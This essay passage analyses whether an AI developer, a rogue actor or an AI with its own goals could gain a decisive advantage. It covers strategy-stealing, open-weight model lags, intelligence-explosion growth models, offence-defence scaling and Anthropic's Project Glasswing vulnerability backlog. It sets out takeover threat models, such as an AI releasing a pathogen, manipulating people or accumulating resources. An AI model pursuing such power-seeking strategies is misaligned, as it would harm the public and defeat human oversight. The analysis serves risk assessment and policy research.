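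By the time a superintelligent agent appeared, other people would have equally capable AI services for planning, intelligence work and defence, and would have had time to prepare. The agent would search for flaws in software that other systems had already checked, and defenders could have anticipated any weapon it designed. Drexler concluded that a well-prepared world could coexist with superintelligent agents, including some that didn't share human values.

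A single frontier model of 2026 can write code, translate and plan, so AI hasn't divided into specialised services as much as Drexler expected. That matters less to his argument than who has the models, because a hostile general system would still face many others working for other people. The bigger difficulty is that Drexler's agent arrives late, whereas the actor in this threat model may be the first to reach a capability. His defenders have also used their tools before the attack comes, but a service that can find every flaw in a hospital's software protects nobody until the hospital installs the repairs.

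### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano stated a related idea more generally in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof that the second player in board games such as Hex can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could adopt the same strategy and be a move ahead. Christiano's assumption is that a group of humans could match any strategy that an AI with its own goals and similar resources might use to gain influence over the long-run future, and gain about as much. A majority could then keep its share by copying whatever a minority does.

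If a rogue actor holds 10 percent of the world's resources, everyone else can be divided into nine groups with 10 percent each. Any of the nine can do what the rogue actor does. If they all do, all ten groups are in the same position, so each can expect a tenth of the eventual influence, and the nine together can expect 90 percent. Cooperating needn't make the nine worse off, since they could always go back to acting separately.

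"Expect" here refers to a statistical average. In a winner-take-all contest, an expected share of 90 percent means a 10 percent chance of losing everything, which is not safe.

The calculation also has to account for how efficiently each side's software uses its chips. If the rogue actor has 10 percent of the world's chips but its software gets three times as much out of each one, it has 30 units of effective capacity against everyone else's 90, or a quarter of the total. If its software is ten times as efficient, it has 100 units against 90, so it holds the majority and the argument works in its favour.

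Christiano listed many ways in which the assumption could fail:

- **Alignment may be too hard.** If people can build powerful AI but can't make it pursue their goals, copying a rival that gives its systems free rein would mean losing control themselves. Even if early systems are aligned, human values may get lost as each generation of AI builds the next.
- **Humans are fragile.** People need food and clean air, and an AI system doesn't. It could release a pathogen that would hurt its opponents and leave it unharmed, and humans couldn't do the same to it.
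- **People can be persuaded.** An opponent might manipulate people into handing over their resources or changing what they want. Some goals may also be easier to promote than others.
- **Threats favour whoever has less to lose.** An actor that doesn't mind widespread destruction can use it to extract concessions. The majority could make the same threat but would hate to carry it out.
- **Recklessness can pay.** An actor may accept a high risk of catastrophe in return for moving faster.
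- **People want other things besides influence.** They want to enjoy their lives and take time to decide what kind of future they would like. A rival interested only in the long run can invest everything it has.

He also included a more exotic problem about simulated worlds.

The last item on the list can reverse even a 90/10 split, though slowly. If the majority spends much of its income and grows by 5 percent a year, while the rogue actor reinvests and grows by 10 percent, the rogue actor catches up after about 47 years.

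Christiano was thinking of AI systems with their own goals, and several of his exceptions matter less when humans run the rival project. For example, a dictator, unlike an AI system, needs clean air. Recklessness and threats remain a problem with either kind of opponent. Secrecy is another problem, because nobody can copy a strategy in time without knowing or guessing what it is.

### How far behind the followers are

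These arguments depend on rivals having comparable systems, and at least among released models, they do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index in October, with a new Google model and another Anthropic model tied close behind. So the nearest rival to a leading American company is usually another American company.

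Open-weight models show how quickly capabilities spread beyond these companies. Raschka measures how many days each one lags behind the first publicly available closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) to score as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, 29 days later. Earlier open-weight releases lagged by 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3). The lag has gone up and down since 2024, with no steady trend towards zero.

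Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models depend on the test. Epoch AI estimates four months on its general index, allowing for measurement error, or six if the open-weight model must score strictly higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by how long a task they can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the lag in hacking and related skills, as does Britain's AI Security Institute, whose finding appears in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

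| Ability measured | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General | 93 days | Raschka, December |
| General | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI, May |
| Length of tasks | about 4.4 months | Mozilla, September |
| Cyber | 6–7 months | Barry, October |
| Cyber | 4–7 months | Semafor, August |

Because the best open-weight model is Chinese, Raschka's figure also gives a rough upper limit on how far released Chinese models trail American ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, puts the gap between the two countries' top models at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Such percentages can mislead, because a model that scores 94 percent on a test fails twice as often as one that scores 97.

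A lag of about three months is remarkably short for a country with roughly a seventh of America's compute. It suggests that a follower needs much less compute than the leader, at least while the leader sells access to its models.

### Accusations of distillation

American companies say that Chinese developers train their models on American models' answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek built R1 this way from OpenAI's o1, according to AI Frontiers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with Claude. Neither accusation shows how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation.

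In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) want researchers to work out what would happen if the Americans slowed down or stopped releasing models. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what those developers get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. They single out distillation as a plausibly significant influence that could be curbed. If the American contribution is large, Chinese developers can keep pace only with a leader that lets them use its models. A leader that kept its best systems to itself might then pull away, although rivals could still obtain some of its progress through theft and espionage.

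### What a short lag leaves out

All of these measurements start from a model's public release. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a follower matches it in October and publishes the weights immediately. The measured lag is three months, but the follower reached that capability nine months after the leader. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, so its own estimate may also be too low.

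Developers that appear to be behind could also be keeping strong models secret. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that the Chinese may well "have things privately that are really, really good". He offered no evidence of such a model, but public rankings couldn't rule one out, least of all one from a secret state programme, which would have no reason to submit its models.

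A short lag would also be worth more to the leader during a takeoff, as in Bostrom's picture of the two cyclists.

If the lag is short, the number of dangerous actors grows faster. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that the Firefox attacks using GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, cost only about $1,000 for each of six releases. Firefox has more than 200 million users. Fearon worries more about the spread of dangerous capabilities than about a superpower with a decisive lead. He writes that if AI let anyone design and release a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

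The lag also determines how long defenders have to prepare before other developers gain the same capability. In the example of the software flaws, repairs took nine months and other developers were six months behind, so those developers could exploit the flaws for three months. If the lag were three months, they could exploit the flaws for six. If there were no lag, the first actor would have no head start, but every developer could exploit the flaws for the full nine months.

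## How a lead grows with computing power and money

A follower can stay exactly six months behind a leader and still fall further behind in what its systems can do, like the second of Bostrom's two cyclists. Suppose two developers are improving their software efficiency, meaning how much AI work they get out of a given set of chips. The leader starts at 1 and doubles its efficiency once in the first six months, twice in the next six and three times in the six after that, so it reaches 2, then 8, then 64. The follower makes the same improvements six months later. The leader's efficiency is therefore 2 times the follower's in month 6, 4 times in month 12 and 8 times in month 18.

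If each developer had doubled its efficiency once every six months instead, the leader would have stayed ahead by a factor of 2 throughout. So a constant lead in time produces a growing gap in capability only while progress accelerates. The dispute over runaway leaders is therefore largely about whether AI research will accelerate, and for how long.

### A feedback model of AI research

Better software lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further. But the easy improvements go first. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out an equation that combines the two effects. Recent work on AI has adapted it from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones:

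rate of change of A = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is software efficiency and C is compute, so C × A is the amount of AI labour available to the developer. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers working at the same time get less than twice as much done. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

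Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ − β) when compute is constant. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses a single returns parameter, r, which equals λ ÷ β in this simple version. It answers a practical question: when the total research effort to date doubles, how many times does software efficiency double? Growth accelerates only if r is greater than 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the combined exponent on A, which also has its turning point at 1.)

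Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turn this into a rule for how long each doubling takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The number p is smaller when researchers get in each other's way or have to wait for experiments. Davidson and Houlden use 0.3 in their central assumptions. With that value, each doubling takes about 9 percent longer than the last if r = 0.7, and about 5 percent less time if r = 1.3.

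Suppose the leader's first doubling takes a month, and a follower with the same number of chips starts from the same point six months later. The table gives the ratio of the leader's software efficiency to the follower's.

| Month | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 64 | 118 |
| 12 | 11 | 64 | about 1,300 |
| 18 | 6 | 64 | about 2.8 million |

The follower is six months behind in every cell. With r = 0.7 it closes most of the gap in capability, and with r = 1.3 it is soon far less capable than the leader. The growth in the last column can't continue for long, because under the rule the leader would complete infinitely many doublings by soon after month 21. Something would have to slow the leader down before then.

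### A fixed supply of chips

The table assumes that neither developer buys more chips. If r is 1.3, a developer can keep accelerating on the chips it already has. A secret project could do this without ordering hardware that might reveal it, and restrictions on new chips wouldn't stop the acceleration.

If r is 0.7, the same developer slows down unless it keeps adding compute. In the simple equation, each doubling of compute leads in the long run to r ÷ (1 − r) doublings of software efficiency, which is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, when r is 0.7. Progress can still be quick, but it depends on who can keep paying for data centres.

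A fixed supply of chips also limits experiments, because extra AI researchers would have more ideas to test but would have to share the same machines. It is unclear how much this matters. In one set of interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by only 40 percent.

The follower in the table has as many chips as the leader. A follower with fewer chips would also fall further behind in time, because the growth rate in the equation is proportional to C^λ. Davidson and Houlden's central value for λ is 0.6, so a developer with half the compute takes about 1.5 times as long (2^0.6) to complete each step.

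According to Epoch AI's figures, China has about a seventh of America's compute. If research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.6, an American project using all of the country's chips would move about 3.2 times as fast as a Chinese project using all of China's (7^0.6 ≈ 3.2). If both projects were fully automated and learned nothing from each other, a step that took the American project six months would take the Chinese one about 19 months, and the lead would grow with each step.

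Released Chinese models actually lag by only about three months, but humans still direct most AI research and ideas still cross borders.

### Forethought's estimates

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when AI can fully automate AI research. They define this as replacing every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their simple model of research, having 30 times as many researchers in parallel speeds up software progress 2.8-fold, and the faster thinking speeds it up another 5.5-fold. The combined speed-up is about 15-fold, even though the amount of thinking grows 900-fold. They use a median speed-up of 8-fold, with a range from 2 to 32, to allow for the easy gains that weaker systems will already have made.

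Two more numbers determine what happens next. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also guess that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before it reached its limits. In the model, r falls steadily as software approaches those limits, so even an explosive start eventually slows down. The simulations hold compute fixed and give these probabilities:

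| AI progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

If AI progressed at three times the ordinary rate, a six-month lead would equal 18 months of ordinary progress. At ten times the ordinary rate, it would equal five years, which is longer than the three years it took to get from GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, to the first ChatGPT. Kokotajlo's argument from military history required a lead of about 30 years. A year of progress in AI isn't equivalent to a year of progress in weapons, so the five-year and 30-year figures aren't directly comparable, but even in Forethought's faster scenario, a six-month lead wouldn't obviously be enough for world domination.

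The weakest part of the estimate is r. The best data come from computer vision, where Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden raise this to 2.8 because efficient training also produces more capable models, and then to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger machines to invent new methods for, and to 1.2 because returns tend to get worse with time.

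Several of these steps are judgement calls, including the initial doubling for capability. Without it, the other adjustments give about 0.6, and progress slows down instead of speeding up. Davidson and Houlden admit that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They also assume that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice. They mention two sceptics, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicts faster progress than most of Forethought's simulations.

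### The time each cycle takes

A developer has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time", and argues that the standard equation leaves it out by treating improvement as continuous.

His point is easiest to see in an example from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, machines double in speed after two years. They then do the research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. By the end of year four, their speed has doubled infinitely many times. But if no cycle can take less than three months, it doubles only five times in that time, a 32-fold gain.

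Progress could still accelerate with a fixed generation time if each generation brought a larger improvement than the last, but it couldn't reach infinity by a particular date. Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can shrink the generation time to almost nothing. An AI system can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but the gains from that are limited. Better methods for the main training run take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

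Ord sketches a plausible course for an explosion. At first, human researchers keep up a steady rate of growth. As AI takes over their work, each cycle gets shorter and growth accelerates. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth continues at a steady but much faster rate, then levels off as the systems approach some ceiling.

If a follower retraced this path six months later, the gap in capability would widen only during the acceleration. It would then stay large until the leader reached the ceiling, and close as the follower caught up over the next six months. A leader seeking a decisive advantage would have to use its lead before the gap closed. Data or hardware could also set a ceiling well below the limits of intelligence itself, and a richer leader might have a higher ceiling than its rivals.

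Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but that the process still worries him. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, developers would make a decade of progress every year.

### Growth that pays for itself

Money can also widen a lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND paper, models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In the model, better AI spreads faster through the leader's economy, and its developers learn from that use how to improve it. Better AI also makes the economy richer, so the leader can afford more data centres. The follower copies what it can and makes investments of its own.

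A lead grows if feedback adds more to it than copying removes. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is 10 percent ahead, and that each year feedback adds 20 percent to the lead and copying removes 30 percent. After ten years, the lead will have shrunk to 3.5 percent. If feedback adds 40 percent instead, the lead will have grown to 26 percent.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. Early leads faded in some, but in others even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance, sometimes without any AI improving itself. Followers benefited much more from acting early, while the gap was small. Late action could still delay or prevent dominance built on investment, but it rarely helped against an intelligence explosion already under way.

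Sytsma's results are for an idealised world in which AI works reliably and can replace human workers perfectly. Sytsma also leaves out misuse and loss of control. Real companies and hospitals would adopt AI more slowly, which would weaken the feedback.

Accelerating growth could, in principle, let one country outgrow the rest of the world without conquering anyone. Suppose an economy of size 1 grows at 10 percent a year, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. The leader starts at 1.2 and everyone else, taken together, at 1. After eight years the leader has reached 30 and the others 5, so the leader's share of the total has risen from 55 to 86 percent. If both had grown at the same fixed rate, the leader's share would have stayed at 55 percent. The example assumes that the others gain nothing from the leader's inventions.

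The source of the growth also affects who gains power. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare three cases: an explosion driven by software alone, one that also involves chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion that also includes chip production. They expect the software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company. A full-stack explosion needs factories and suppliers in many places, so it would spread power across more countries and industries. An external actor with plenty of chips but little industry would therefore benefit most if software alone were enough to drive an explosion.

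### What developers have measured

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its researchers' AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work by mid-August. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

By October the median had reached $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some researchers used as much as $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026). A rival buying the median amount for 100 researchers would pay about $60 million over 250 working days, which is a lot for a small group but very little for a large company or a state.

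The agents are also getting better. In October, they completed without help 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. OpenAI's interviewees still complained about the agents' judgement, but they credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with helping produce important ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

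EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves a model to its users. Tasks where agents often fail could become bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad describes. OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although in September people still set the company's research priorities.

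Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction, with a human supervising, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings.

The best evidence that progress, and not just activity, has sped up comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It found that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. There was no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

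Outside testers disagree about how close AI is to fully automating AI research, or at least emphasise different things. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a new Epoch AI test. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the relevant skills are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Both findings can be true, since agents may improve quickly for some time before they can do the whole job.

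These figures are not enough to work out r, because agent hours and spending measure the effort going into research, while r depends on how much progress that effort produces. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, but that does not mean research became 50 times faster. OpenAI's compute also grew over the year, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better agents from that of more chips.

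Even a good estimate of r would be a limited guide to the future. Ord imagines a system that improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. Under the standard model, this would be the start of growth towards infinity, but the same pattern could continue for years without such growth. He suggests that governments require developers to report their generation times, which would show whether the cycle was still getting shorter.

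OpenAI's September figures also show that a company can switch a large cluster from one project to another within days, without changing its size. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power they used in one kind of training fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

### Three sizes of actor

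The table compares what three kinds of well-resourced actor could do. The small group at the low end has specialist staff and enough money for a few servers.

| | Small group with open weights | Company with one large cluster | Major state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Can adapt an existing model | Can train frontier models from scratch | Can support several frontier projects if it has the chips |
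| Run | A few servers' worth of AI labour | Thousands of AI researchers, but customers compete for the chips | The most copies, if it takes over companies' data centres |
| Steal | Depends on an insider or a careless target | Can hire rivals' staff or distil their models | Has professional spies, and can order domestic companies to hand over weights |
| Hide | Can hide everything in one room | Can hide what the cluster is doing but not the building | Can hide staff, budgets and purpose, though large sites remain visible |

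Running a model requires a minimum amount of hardware. The compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so a group would need at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which means three standard eight-chip servers. At full load, the three servers draw about as much power as a dozen kettles. A group with only one server would have to use a smaller model or run this one very slowly.

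Beyond that minimum, the danger rises fairly smoothly with money. With twice as many chips, an actor can run about twice as many copies of a model, using them to search twice as much software for flaws or write to twice as many potential victims. Turning the fixes in one Firefox release into attacks cost about $1,000, so $100,000 would pay for about a hundred such attempts.

Training has a much higher threshold. In what they call a toy calculation, Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first system able to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, one chip would need about 790,000 years. A company with a million chips could finish in under ten months. One with 100,000 would need about eight years, which is too long to be useful, and the small group with 24 chips would need 33,000 years. Faster chips and better methods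 will bring these numbers down, but a project with a tenth of the compute needed for a frontier model will still only get the equivalent of an older model.

An actor can avoid the training threshold by downloading or stealing a model's weights, but a thief still needs enough resources to defeat the victim's security. A state with a thousand professional hackers might succeed where a hundred separate groups of ten would all fail.

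Suppose a group steals a system that can fully automate AI research, but has only 1 percent of the leader's compute. With λ at 0.6, its research runs at about a sixteenth of the leader's speed, so it makes as much progress in its first year as the leader makes in 23 days. The group has little chance of overtaking anyone, though it could still do great harm with the stolen system.

A major state may already have enough chips to run stolen weights on a large scale. It can also pay for years of research without customers or investors, and protect its data centres with an army. A company with one cluster depends on an electricity supply and a government that could shut it down, unless that government is its partner.

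## Whether defences can be ready in time

A well-resourced attacker can do harm only while its targets are still exposed. AI systems that find weaknesses for attackers can also find them for defenders, so rapid progress could make the world safer or more dangerous. The outcome depends on how much work each side has already done and how long repairs take to reach the people who need them.

### When more effort favours the defender

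The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to withstand a given amount of spending by an attacker. Older definitions often treat it as a fixed ratio, such as three to one. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the balance can shift when both sides spend more, even if they spend equal amounts.

A wall along half a border achieves little, because invaders go round it. Doubling the budget completes the wall, so the second half is worth far more than the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany attacked there in 1940.

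The same logic applies to software. A zero day is a flaw that the people who make and use a program don't know about. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and the defender's is enough to find D. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate the number of zero days the attacker can expect:

zero days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. For a program with 100 flaws and two sides that work equally hard, the results are:

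| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0 |

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search it separately and find equal numbers. Until each has found 50, more searching by both helps the attacker, because they mostly find different flaws. After that, it helps the defender, because fewer flaws remain for the defender to find. To expect one zero day (a flaw the defender hasn't found), the attacker must find 2 flaws if the defender has found 50, 10 if the defender has found 90, and all 100 if the defender has found 99. Once the defender has found all 100, the attacker can't find a zero day however much it spends.

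The model assumes that the two sides search independently, that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime, and that doubling the effort doubles the number of flaws found. If both sides use similar AI tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the table shows. If programmers keep adding flaws, the defender has to find them faster than they appear.

Defenders don't always benefit when both sides spend more. They eventually do if they can afford to protect every point of attack and if full protection at a point reliably stops an attack there. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors miss and would get in each other's way. If one interceptor per missile stops 90 percent of missiles, one gets through in an attack of 10, and 100 get through in an attack of 1,000, even though the defence is a hundred times larger.

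Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions for successful defence look hard to meet there. A program has a finite number of flaws, and a developer can copy a repair to every user at almost no cost. A vaccine has to be given to each person individually, and it may do nothing against the next pathogen. An attacker who can design new pathogens won't run out of ways to attack.

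### Why a safe system may not be enough

Even if careful developers learn to build powerful AI that does what they want, their systems may not be able to protect everyone from a dangerous one built by somebody else. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was pessimistic about this in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). Some developers may not use a safe method even when one is known, and a single careless project might be enough to produce a dangerous system.

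Byrnes argued that destruction is often easier than protection. A system that doesn't care about people could release a pathogen or start a war, while a protective system would have to keep billions of people alive. Careful developers would also restrict their systems. They would want to check plans before approving them, and might not trust the AI with weapons or with control of other people's computers. Safety work might also make the systems slower or less capable.

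The law is one restriction on defensive AI. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a defensive AI answers to people or companies who are liable for what it does. It might be able to stop a hostile system but not be allowed to, for instance because that system runs on computers in another country. If it broke the law anyway, the public backlash could be severe.

Governments can loosen such limits. In 2021 an American court let the FBI delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of privately owned Microsoft Exchange email servers without asking the owners. But the FBI did not fix the flaw the hackers had used, and the court's authority ended at the US border. An AI system defending hospitals and power stations around the world would need the consent of thousands of owners, or new laws.

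Drexler argues that a world already full of capable AI services could withstand a hostile newcomer, but this depends on the owners of those services having acted beforehand. Others conclude that responsible developers must build powerful AI first so that they can defend everyone else.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

Defenders can prepare while only a cautious developer has a dangerous capability. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" in her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), and Delaney and Acharya borrowed the term for their early-access proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag between closed and open-weight models in much the same way, as preparation time, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

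Every step of the repair has to fit into that time. Suppose defenders need one month to find the flaws in a system, two to check and report them, half a month to write the fixes and four to get everyone to install them. That makes 7.5 months, so a six-month buffer is too short. If AI cuts the search from a month to a day, the total is still about 6.5 months, which is too long. Checking, reporting and installation account for six of those months, and they are slow because they involve other people.

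A buffer also protects only against those who get the capability later, and not against a hostile first developer.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried the idea on a large scale in 2026. On April 7 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, whose partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls this a "differential access program" in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

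*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May 22 update, reports that the project's roughly 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software within weeks. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

Anthropic used an AI model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and much of the internet depends on them. The model found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that runs on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated as serious. About 91 percent were real flaws, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

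Repairs were much slower than discovery. By May 22 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reporting. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Many of the reports were less than 90 days old, and finders usually wait 90 days before publishing details.

The backlog was still growing months later. Anthropic runs a public dashboard for flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) recorded its May figures in a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

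| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fixed 532 flaws in those 164 days, or about three a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. At that rate, they would need more than three and a half years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived. The real time is probably somewhat shorter, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and some of the reports that Anthropic sent without outside checks will be false alarms. But Anthropic also had about 33,000 other possible flaws that it had not yet reported.

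Companies that own their code moved faster because they didn't have to persuade a volunteer to fix it. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product fixed more than 2,100 flaws using a less capable public model.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. If each side finds 90 flaws out of 100 but the defender has fixed only 12, the attacker has about 79 usable flaws (90 × 88 ÷ 100), compared with 9 if the defender had fixed all 90 it found. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but this shifts the balance towards the defender only when repairs keep up.

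Similar tools also find similar flaws. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's records in *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* and found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Such overlap helps the defender in the formula, but it also means that when repairs are slow, an attacker may well find a flaw that defenders know about and haven't fixed.

### How soon others caught up

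Anthropic's rivals were close behind, though the gap varied by skill. On May 14, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing programs to exploit them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and combined about fifteen tests into a single index. Most of the tests measured how well a model can turn a flaw into an attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal because they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

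The review found less clear evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of these flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. Both save human time, which defenders are short of.

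Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. That day, eight weeks into the buffer, it added about 150 organisations to the programme, including more from the power, water and health sectors, which the first group had barely covered.

Three weeks later, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that restricting access was already becoming pointless. Uren read a joint warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies no longer thought such capabilities could be kept from malicious users.

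Open-weight models still trailed closed ones at that point. In AISI's July tests, the best of them performed at about the level of closed models that predated Mythos Preview. The Chinese model Kimi K3 also remained well behind the leading American systems, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came much closer. Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview. The buffer between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of a roughly comparable model that anyone could download therefore lasted about seven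 months. On November 2, two days before the buffer ended, more than 4,400 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known fix.

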